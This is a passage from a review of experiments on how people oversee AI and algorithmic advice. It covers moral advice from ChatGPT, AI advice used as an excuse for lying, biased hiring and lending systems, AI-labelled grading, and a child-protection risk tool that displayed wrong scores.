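The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both their advisor and its recommendation. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who ignored the advice may have been less likely to remember it, so leaving them out could make the advice seem more influential than it was.

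Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge dilemma experiment in May 2023 with 1,269 participants, again counting only those who passed these checks. Some read ChatGPT's recommendation with its reasons, and others read only the recommendation. The table shows how many people approved of pushing the stranger in both experiments.

| Experiment and advice | ChatGPT named: advised for / against | "Moral advisor": advised for / against |
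|---|---|---|
| December 2022, with reasons | 63% / 25% | 72% / 17% |
| May 2023, with reasons | 70% / 27% | 75% / 18% |
| May 2023, without reasons | 77% / 23% | 78% / 19% |

By the time the researchers wrote up the second experiment, ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side. A chatbot may still do so on everyday questions, though, because it may not notice that they have a moral side. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as an expert's, but did not affect every decision. For example, people did not follow it when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

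### Selfish advice from a newer model

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. The model wrote one text arguing for keeping the promise and another for taking the extra money.

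In the first experiment, 189 participants read either selfish or unselfish advice and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable but did not follow the philosopher's advice more closely.

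In the second experiment, 490 people asked a chatbot their own questions before it advised them on a dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give useless answers to those questions. When asked about teammates who were not doing their share, for example, it recommended daily interpretive dance. People rated this version far lower, but its advice on the dilemma sounded sensible, and they changed their answers as much as people who had used the good version. Selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average and unselfish advice by 15.

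This difference resembles the asymmetry in the die-roll task and has the same weakness. In a later experiment with the same two dilemmas, people's first answers were already well towards the unselfish end, which left more room to move towards the selfish end.

That later experiment, with 663 people, used only selfish advice and varied the reasons given for it. A recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons did not increase the effect. Absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops become sentient and may feel unappreciated, made answers about 7 points *less* selfish. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, follow it. An overseer with this habit would catch a ridiculous recommendation from a machine but miss a bad one that seemed plausible.

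### Cadets with a robot advisor

All these participants met their advisor online for a few minutes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an advisor for three months in simulated command exercises. The advisor was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

At the end, the cadets considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save every civilian but lead to about 6 million deaths in total, while sacrificing all the civilians would lead to about 4 million. After the cadets first chose, the advisor recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. After they chose again, it recommended that they minimise civilian deaths instead.

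After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot advisor and 10 of the 21 with a human advisor changed their answer. The median answer moved one step towards sacrificing civilians. After the second recommendation, 28 of these 30 changed their answer again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

A machine's moral advice can therefore influence people who know the machine well and are training for the kind of decision it advises on. The size of the effect is uncertain, because every cadet received advice and some might have changed their answer simply because someone asked again. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the advisors. The first recommendation was contested rather than plainly unethical, since it would have saved 2 million lives, and no cadet stood to gain from either choice.

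Some cadets rejected the robot's authority outright, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the robot changed as large a share of answers as the human advisor did. People's stated trust in machines seems to be a poor predictor of how they respond to a particular piece of advice.

### Trust or excuse

People who follow a machine's bad advice may be deferring or exploiting, and the experiments differ in how well they can separate the two.

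Trust in the advisor's knowledge is unlikely to explain the results of the die-roll task. The advisor never saw the die, so it could not correct someone who had just rolled a 2. At most, participants could trust it about what was normal or acceptable in the study. Trust should also have made people follow honest advice, but only the profitable advice had a clear effect. Both points favour the explanation that people used the profitable advice as an excuse, although the second is weaker because honest advice could not have changed behaviour much.

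If participants used the advice as an excuse, they do not seem to have done so mainly by shifting blame to the advisor. Leib and colleagues asked them to divide responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (entirely mine) to 100 (entirely the advisor's). The average was 28, with no significant difference between human and AI advisors. People who gave the advisor more responsibility did not report higher numbers, whereas people who found lying more justifiable did. Participants seem to have used the advice to make lying feel acceptable while still regarding it as their own act.

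Nobody could profit in the dilemma experiments, so they can't show people using advice as an excuse for profit. They can show deference, but trust in the advisor does not explain it well. People followed the chatbot's advice even when it had just given them useless answers, and Ikeda found that susceptibility to advice was unrelated to trust in AI but higher among people who were afraid of being wrong.

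Krügel and colleagues argue that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a difficult moral choice, and then find reasons for having followed it. In the May 2023 experiment, people who had followed advice that came with reasons rated it as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same text came from a moral advisor (4.31 compared with 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). They also saw ChatGPT as less of a moral authority. The researchers think people exaggerated how plausible the advice was to make up for ChatGPT's lower moral authority. But participants may have expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and been pleasantly surprised.

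Someone who follows advice to escape a hard choice is deferring, but better information about the machine would not necessarily stop them.

A cleaner test would pay half the participants in the die-roll task a flat fee whatever they reported. If dishonest advice raised reports only among those whose pay depended on what they reported, people would be using the advice to profit. Experimenters could also let people choose an advisor after seeing what each one usually recommends. Someone who wants guidance has a reason to choose an advisor with good judgment, while someone who wants an excuse would look for one that tends to recommend the profitable option.

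### Does it help to disclose the source?

In the die-roll task, telling people that dishonest advice came from an AI did not make them report more honestly. The average report was 4.59 when the source was undisclosed and 4.61 when people knew it was an AI. Policymakers often propose requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI, so that people can judge the advice accordingly.

However, the experiment compared people who knew the source of their advice with people who knew only that there was a 50% chance it came from an AI. It did not test how people react when they firmly believe a person is advising them and then learn that it is a machine. People could easily hold that mistaken belief, since participants who had to guess the source were right only half the time.

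In the trolley experiments, naming ChatGPT as the source may have helped slightly by weakening the advice's influence, but most of the influence remained. In December 2022, the advice changed approval of pushing the stranger by 55 percentage points when it was attributed to a moral advisor and by 38 when attributed to ChatGPT. In May 2023, the changes were 57 and 43 points when the advice gave reasons, and 59 and 54 when it didn't. The difference between the sources wasn't significant in either experiment, though it came close in the first (p = 0.054), and the change was smaller with ChatGPT in all three comparisons.

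More detailed disclosure did not clearly help either. People followed an algorithm after reading that it imitated criminals, and they followed a chatbot after seeing it give bad answers. Disclosure can only protect people who would discount the advice if they knew its source. It does little for people who want relief from a hard choice, and even less for people who want an excuse to take the money.

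Krügel and colleagues recommend teaching people about the limits of AI, for example by having them ask a chatbot for arguments on the other side. Tossell and colleagues suggest that advisors present competing values together. The cadets' responses partly support this, since an opposing recommendation undid much of the effect of the first. But the cadets had no money at stake. If the bank's software gave the lending officer arguments for entering both the true income and the false one, an officer with a bonus to protect would still have the argument for the false one as an excuse.

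## Do overseers correct discrimination when they gain nothing from it?

People in the die-roll task earned more by lying, so they may have followed bad advice for the money. A lending officer on a flat salary earns nothing extra when software refuses an applicant from a minority district. If selfishness were the main obstacle to oversight, this officer should correct the refusal. Several experiments put people in roughly this position, where a machine discriminated or made mistakes and they gained little or no money by leaving its decision alone.

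### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

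The applicants were 528 people from the two countries who had completed two tasks that February. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points (about €4.30), which grew to 300 through an investment, and they chose how much of the 300 to repay. The researchers therefore knew how good a worker or borrower each applicant had been. On average, applicants solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

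The researchers used these results to train two kinds of system to pick the best applicants. The fair system used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, which stood in for a job interview. The discriminatory system, which the researchers called generic, also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out the two traits is a crude way to make a system fair, but the researchers first tried more sophisticated methods, which could not protect both traits at once.

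Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair system and a third had the discriminatory one. Both systems graded every applicant and showed how much weight they gave to each characteristic. The researchers also told people with the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These overseers therefore had an unusually good chance to notice the discrimination, and they could choose the applicant the system graded lower.

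One choice says little about bias, because the applicants in a pair usually differed in several ways. Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much each difference mattered across all the choices:

Probability of choosing the first applicant = *a* + *b*₁ × Woman + *b*₂ × Italian + terms for education, age, income and interview score

"Woman" equals 1 if the first applicant is a woman and the second a man, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if they have the same gender. If *a* is 0.5 and *b*₁ is 0.05, a woman beats an otherwise identical man 55% of the time. A negative *b*₁ means professionals favour men. "Italian" works the same way.

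Professionals who decided alone favoured women over similar men, and Germans over similar Italians. The fair system removed the preference for women but did not reduce the preference for Germans. Professionals who used the discriminatory system favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. Overseers who knew that a system might lead them to discriminate, and who were free to ignore it, still shifted their choices towards the system's.

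### Ignoring the advice and following it equally

The EU Policy Lab, the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, has summarised it in two ways that seem to conflict. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one.

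Overseers followed the two systems about equally, but neither very much. Even when a system gave one applicant a much better grade than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50%, and always following the system would have given 100%. Before the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues had wrongly predicted that people would follow the fair system more often.

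Even advice with so little influence can turn a preference for women into a preference for men if the original preference is also weak. In an invented example, professionals who decide alone choose women over similar men 52% of the time. If advice that usually favours men lowers this figure by four points, to 48%, they now choose men 52% of the time, even though they reject much of the advice.

A bank that checked only how often its officers overrode the software could therefore mistake frequent overrides for independent judgment, even if their decisions as a whole still followed the software's bias.

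### What the overseers brought with them

Before they saw any applicants, the professionals rated how important each characteristic was to them, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (high), and named the type of applicant they preferred. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the study, reports that only 17% rated gender as irrelevant and only 10% rated nationality as irrelevant. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones.

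These preferences influenced their choices. Professionals were also less likely to choose an applicant from the other country than their stated preferences implied, so they probably did not recognise some of their bias, or did not want to admit it. But few of them seem to have been strongly prejudiced. When the researchers asked whether men or women, and Germans or Italians, were more honest, reliable and hard-working, the answers were close to neutral on average.

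Professionals' discriminatory preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair system, the discriminatory system or none. The fair system did not reduce the effect of their own bias, and the discriminatory system added its bias to theirs without strengthening it. The first summary's statement that overseers ignored the advice "in line with their discriminatory preferences" could suggest that they overrode the system mainly to discriminate, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

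Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and small workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. These volunteers are too few to represent all 1,411, but their answers suggest a motive that a flat salary would not remove. A lending officer with no bonus may still leave a biased refusal in place because they believe the bank wants fewer defaults.

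### The discriminatory system paid slightly better

The professionals in the study earned more if they chose better applicants, so it was not a pure test of how people oversee algorithms when they have nothing to gain. Bankers received what one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. Recruiters received 4 points for each sum that one of their chosen workers had solved. The table compares the applicants they chose with the ones the systems recommended.

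| Average result | No system | Fair system | Discriminatory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals would have earned more by following either system, and the most by following the discriminatory one. Its recommendations were worth about €0.21 more than the fair system's in lending and €0.62 more in hiring, at the experiment's exchange rate. The real advantage was probably smaller, because the researchers trained the systems on the same applicants and never tested them on new ones.

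If the professionals had wanted to profit from discrimination, they should have followed the discriminatory system more closely than the fair one, but they did not. This makes exploitation an unlikely explanation. It remains possible because nobody told the professionals how well their choices had turned out, so they may not have realised that the discriminatory system paid better. Gaudeul and colleagues call the overseers' behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it would do better than they would. This reluctance cost the professionals money and did not make their decisions fair.

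### When the candidates are equally good

An experiment from the University of Washington came closer to removing participants' stake in the decision, because it paid them $8.65 whatever they chose. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States screen job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 hiring decisions.

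For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant chose him. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

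Participants first chose candidates without an AI. In the next three rounds, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Neutral recommendations named one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased ones always named two candidates from the same group. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers based it on measurements of how often three existing language models preferred white candidates. Other participants saw a bias of the same size towards non-white candidates.

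The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants did so by choosing both white candidates. The participants' figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
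| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without an AI, participants did not significantly favour either group. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but most still followed it. When the AI always recommended the white candidates for high-paid jobs, participants chose both of them 90% of the time.

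The participants' own attitudes do not seem to explain this. Wilson and colleagues measured what participants said about different racial groups and how quickly they associated those groups with high or low status, but neither measure helped predict their choices. The bias came almost entirely from the machine, whereas the European professionals also had some bias of their own.

Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were less influenced by them, but still influenced. When the AI always recommended non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without an AI. Wilson and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

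These participants followed the AI closely, whereas the European professionals followed strong advice only slightly more often than chance. One likely reason is that the four qualified candidates were equally good, so the recommendation was the easiest way to choose among them. The European applicants differed in age, education and income, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose one over another. The Washington participants were also members of the public with little time, and nobody had warned them that the AI might discriminate. The two studies can't show which of these differences mattered most.

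In a Brookings Institution commentary, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers conclude that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate the AI's bias. The experiment clearly shows that participants failed to mitigate it, but it is less clear that they tried to identify it, because the researchers had told them that the study was about efficiency and about whether people and AI make similar choices. It was also reasonable to follow the recommendation when choosing between two equally good candidates, so no single choice was wrong, and participants could not see the pattern across all the choices.

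A real recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time has the same problem. Stanford University (2026) has since reported that AI hiring tools made racially biased decisions on many job applications, so there is bias for recruiters to catch.

### A wrong mark from a machine or a colleague

Neither experiment tested whether people would have treated the same recommendation differently if it had come from a person, and nor did the power-to-take game. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made this comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers, who had no personal stake in the result. The researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey.

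Each teacher reviewed a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers chose at random whether to say that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. They also varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. Some exercises had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and others had only one right and deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so the error was easy to find.

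The teachers then gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair one:

Fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Original mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 larger (0.10 to 0.50 larger) |
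| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | 0.11 smaller (0.63 smaller to 0.41 larger) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers believed an AI had given it, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, region and experience. Without this adjustment, the gap was 0.20 points larger, or about 14%. Either way, the effect is modest, since teachers corrected roughly half of the error whichever label they saw.

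When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but that result alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. So the teachers deferred to AI more than to a colleague when it was strict, rather than simply deferring to AI.

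The researchers suggest that harshness makes an AI look competent, but the reason for the effect remains uncertain. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. However, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller for harsh marks. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit their choice.

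Familiarity with technology did not protect teachers from the effect, which was clear among those who felt confident with technology, those with postgraduate degrees and those under 51, but not among the others. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so younger or more confident teachers may not be more vulnerable. Still, the results give employers no reason to assume that enthusiastic users of AI will oversee it better.

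This experiment tested unfairness to a single pupil, not discrimination between groups. Still, it shows that labelling a decision as a machine's can make overseers correct it less, even when the error is visible and they gain nothing from it. A refused loan is also a harsh decision, so a lending officer might be slower to overturn a refusal by software than one by a colleague, but the study did not test lending decisions.

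### Overseers who wanted to be accurate

If overseers fail only because they don't care enough, paying them for correct answers should help. In autumn 2021, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 participants to predict pupils' results in a maths test, and participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy. The experiment is therefore evidence about accuracy, not about ethics.

Participants who had to accept a recommendation were off by 17.4 percentiles on average. Those who could adjust it were off by 18.0, so their changes made the predictions slightly worse. They changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not just approving whatever they saw. They changed the worst recommendations slightly less often than the others (60% versus 64%) and made smaller changes to them.

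In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants changed an algorithm's recommendations as often as another person's, but they made smaller changes to the algorithm's. The changes were probably not smaller just because people who trusted algorithms chose them. Participants got the source they had not chosen 40% of the time, and they did not clearly treat a source differently when they had chosen it.

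These overseers had a good reason to correct mistakes, but they could not tell where the mistakes were because they saw the same pupil profile that the algorithm used. If a pupil with a weak profile did unexpectedly well, the overseer's and the algorithm's predictions would both have been too low. A lending officer who sees only the data behind the software's score may likewise be unable to find its worst errors, however much they want to.

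### Reading the same score differently

Overseers can treat groups unequally by relying on a machine more for one group than for another. Green and Chen (2019) gave an early demonstration of this in *Disparate Interactions*. In June 2018, they asked 554 members of the US public to estimate the risk that defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, and some saw an algorithm's risk score. The algorithm did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race.

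Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's estimates:

Influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Here *r* is the algorithm's score for a defendant, *c* is the average estimate by people who did not see the score, and *t* is the average estimate by people who did. If the score is 50%, people who don't see it estimate a 30% risk, and people who see it estimate 42%, the score's influence is (42 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 0.6.

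When the score was lower than people's own estimates of how dangerous a defendant was, it had the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was about 26% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

Participants also estimated a higher risk than the algorithm more often for Black defendants (30% of cases) than for white defendants (22%). Race itself did not significantly predict these departures from the algorithm's score. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The algorithm had already accounted for these, so participants in effect counted them twice.

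Someone can therefore produce an unequal result without meaning to. For example, a lending officer might count a low income as a reason to refuse a loan when the software has already lowered the applicant's score because of it. If applicants from one ethnic group have lower incomes on average, the officer's extra caution falls mostly on them.

These participants were not judges, and the experiment is several years old. But the Joint Research Centre's study later found a different form of the same problem among professionals. In both cases, people could still discriminate even though the system did not use a protected trait.

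### Why a fairer algorithm may leave the bias in place

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain how this can happen. The decision-maker in the model wants to be accurate but starts out believing the difference between two groups is larger than it is.

Suppose a lending officer believes that applicants from group A repay 20 percentage points more of their loans than applicants from group B with the same income, when the true difference is 5 points. The bank's algorithm ignores group membership and correctly predicts that applicants with this income repay 80% on average. The officer accepts this average but learns nothing from it about the difference between the groups. If the groups are the same size, the officer now expects 90% from group A and 70% from group B, so the mistaken gap of 20 points remains.

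If the algorithm instead makes a separate prediction for each group, it will tend to predict about 82.5% for A and 77.5% for B. The officer can now see that the difference is smaller than expected. In the model's simplest version, the officer's new estimate of the gap is, on average:

New gap = *w* × 20 + (1 − *w*) × 5, where *w* = σ² / (σ² + *n*τ²/2)

The weight *w* measures how strongly the officer holds on to the old belief. It falls if the prediction is based on more past cases (a larger *n*) or the officer was less certain to begin with (a larger τ²), and rises if individual repayments vary more (a larger σ²). If *w* is 0.2, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8.

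If the bank let the algorithm decide alone, the version that ignores groups would treat similar applicants from A and B identically, while the version that considers groups would treat them differently. But when the biased officer makes the final decision, the version that ignores groups leaves the larger gap. Gillis and colleagues therefore argue that no one can judge the fairness of the final decisions by examining the algorithm alone. They do not conclude that algorithms should always use protected traits, since there may be other reasons to leave them out.

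A preliminary experiment in the 2023 version of the paper gives the model some support. 1,241 people predicted other people's scores in a maths test, given the average score of earlier test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants predicted that men would do better overall, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the predicted difference was close to zero. However, participants did not rate women below men of the same age and education, so they seem to have misunderstood how education related to each gender's scores rather than thought less of women in general.

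The Joint Research Centre's results only partly fit the model. With the Centre's fair system, which ignored gender and nationality, the professionals' bias over nationality remained, as the model predicts. Their preference for women disappeared, which the model does not predict. The professionals may have learned something about gender from the system after all, because it showed them that it rated gender as irrelevant. But it also rated nationality as irrelevant, without the same effect.

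The home bias may have been harder to reduce because it was partly a preference rather than a mistaken belief. In the model, the decision-maker wants only to be accurate, so better information reduces the bias. But a professional who prefers to hire people from their own country might know how well other applicants perform and still turn them down.

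## What makes people correct a machine's wrong decision?

The overseers in the hiring, lending and grading experiments left much of the machines' bias or error uncorrected. Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better while doing their ordinary jobs with real families.

People call the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, and staff decide whether to investigate the rest. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. Its first version used county records, such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services, to predict whether a child would enter foster care or someone would report the family again. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff could skip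 the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

For more than a year, a glitch made some of the tool's scores wrong. Its database queries sometimes returned a zero instead of the real figure, so a family with a long history of reports could look like it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen across 11,802 calls.

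When the tool marked a call as mandatory, staff sent it for investigation 66% of the time overall, but only 57% of the time when the mark was a mistake. They overrode mistaken marks more often, but still followed more than half of them. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, because a mistaken mark means only that the foster-care score should have been below 18.

Staff dealt better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigators then offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests staff had picked the right families. They responded much less to scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Perhaps they worried more about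 missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

The staff also had information the tool lacked. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family in the county's data system, where the figures were still correct. Many had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool showed them only a score, without the figures behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the figures might have exposed the glitch, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

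The staff may never have noticed that a particular score was wrong. A worker who decides to investigate after reading a file full of earlier reports will agree with the true score more often than with the displayed one, even if they pay little attention to the tool. An overseer can therefore correct a machine's decision just by judging the case well.

However, in a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) point out that the glitch's errors depended partly on the characteristics of the case, so staff may have been responding to those characteristics. After adjusting for the type of allegation, the worker and the month, they again found that staff overrode wrong recommendations in most cases. But staff had a slight tendency to follow the tool when they needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call.

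New staff may be worse at correcting a tool's mistakes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the tool's scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This is only a correlation, and following the scores more closely isn't always worse. Still, an agency might lose its ability to correct a tool as its experienced staff leave.

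### Did the staff reduce racial disparities?

A miscalculated score is an error rather than an unethical decision, but *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined something closer to discrimination at the same agency. It compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone and the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that policy, the share of children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher under the staff's actual decisions.

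In April 2022 the county sent the researchers better data, and they repeated the analysis. The table shows the new figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (2015–16) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
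| Tool alone (imaginary, 2016–18) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool (2016–18) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which could widen the gap by itself. But the gap would also have been larger in relative terms, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16% under the staff's decisions. Cheng and colleagues also tried other cut-off scores from 10 to 20, and the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's every time, although a cut-off of 15 gave nearly the widest gap for the tool.

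The gap in the staff's decisions hardly changed after the tool arrived, so they may have reduced the tool's disparity by deciding much as they had before. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because Black children in the county might have had greater need of help on average. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the staff (51.0% against 46.5%), but with the new data the staff were right more often (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

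Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how staff disagreed with the tool. Many thought it gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and too little to the current allegation. One caseworker wanted to drop a call with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a call with a very low score because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. Staff also discussed doubtful cases with each other.

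Some caseworkers deliberately took racial bias in who gets reported into account. But one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Black families in the county had more contact with public services, so a caseworker who gave that contact less weight would narrow the gap without trying to. Good intentions towards an individual family may therefore be enough to reduce a bias the overseer isn't thinking about. The interviews can't confirm this, since they took place three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer version of the tool.

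*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the tool more credit. It dismisses the comparison with an automated policy as purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. The study instead compares calls from before and after staff began using the tool, drawing on 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, calls about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest, at 6.0 points, among the calls with the highest scores, most of which went to investigation by default. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution.

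Fogliato and colleagues had found no significant change in disparities, but they studied a much shorter period. In the longer study, the overall gap widened again in later years, although the improvement among the highest-scoring calls lasted.

The two comparisons are compatible. Black children had higher scores on average, so staff would have investigated them much more often if they had followed the scores alone. But before the tool, staff also investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score, and the default seems to have led them to treat high-scoring families more alike. So staff may have reduced the disparity that the scores alone would have produced, and the tool may have reduced the disparity between families with the same score.

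*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child protection system, provides stronger evidence that a score can help, because it randomized which workers could see the score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that only about 4% of the children in that system were Black.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

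The hotline staff used their own judgment to correct a machine's. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) tested whether people correct their own bias more readily when they think it belongs to a machine. Callahan (2024), in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, reports that the research consisted of nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants.

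Participants rated things such as Airbnb listings or Lyft drivers. The researchers later showed them a set of ratings and said these were either their own or an algorithm's. Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* explains that in some experiments, the "algorithm's" ratings were really the participant's own. People saw more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm. In the final experiment they could change the ratings, and they were more likely to correct for bias when the ratings were attributed to an algorithm.

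Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports that people saw more bias in the algorithm than in their own decisions, even when they could earn a cash bonus for judging bias as another participant had, and even when they belonged to the disadvantaged group. Morewedge suggests that finding bias in an algorithm is less threatening than finding it in oneself. People also saw bias in other people's decisions as easily as in those of algorithms trained on their own decisions. What matters therefore seems to be whether people think the decisions are their own, and attributing them to a colleague might have worked as well as attributing them to an algorithm.

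A wish to think well of oneself could explain both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from the power-to-take game, in which people asked for more instead of correcting the machine. Someone who gains from a machine's greedy request can keep the money and tell themselves that the machine started it. Someone looking at a biased rating has no money to keep, but they have a reason to defend the rating if it is their own. Attributing the rating to an algorithm removes that reason. In both cases, the machine's involvement makes it easier for the person to think well of themselves. Whether they then correct the wrong may depend on how much they would lose by doing so.

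An experimenter could test this by paying participants more for leaving a biased rating uncorrected. If people still corrected the "algorithm's" ratings more than their own, the effect would hold even when correcting a bias meant earning less. If they stopped correcting them, the label that helps people admit a bias would also help them profit from it.

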